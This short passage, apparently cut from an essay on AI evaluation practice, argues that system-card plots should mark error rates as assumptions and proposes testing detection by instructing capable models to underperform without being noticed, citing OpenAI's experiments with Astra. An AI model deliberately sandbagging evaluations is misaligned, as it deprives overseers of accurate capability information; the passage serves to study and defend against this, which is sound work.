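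A system card that includes such a plot should therefore label the error rates as assumptions and shade the whole range of plausible results, rather than present the plot as a finding. Developers can measure part of the sensitivity directly by taking models known to do well on a test, telling them to underperform, and reporting how often they score below the threshold without anyone noticing. OpenAI's experiments with Astra already come close to this.
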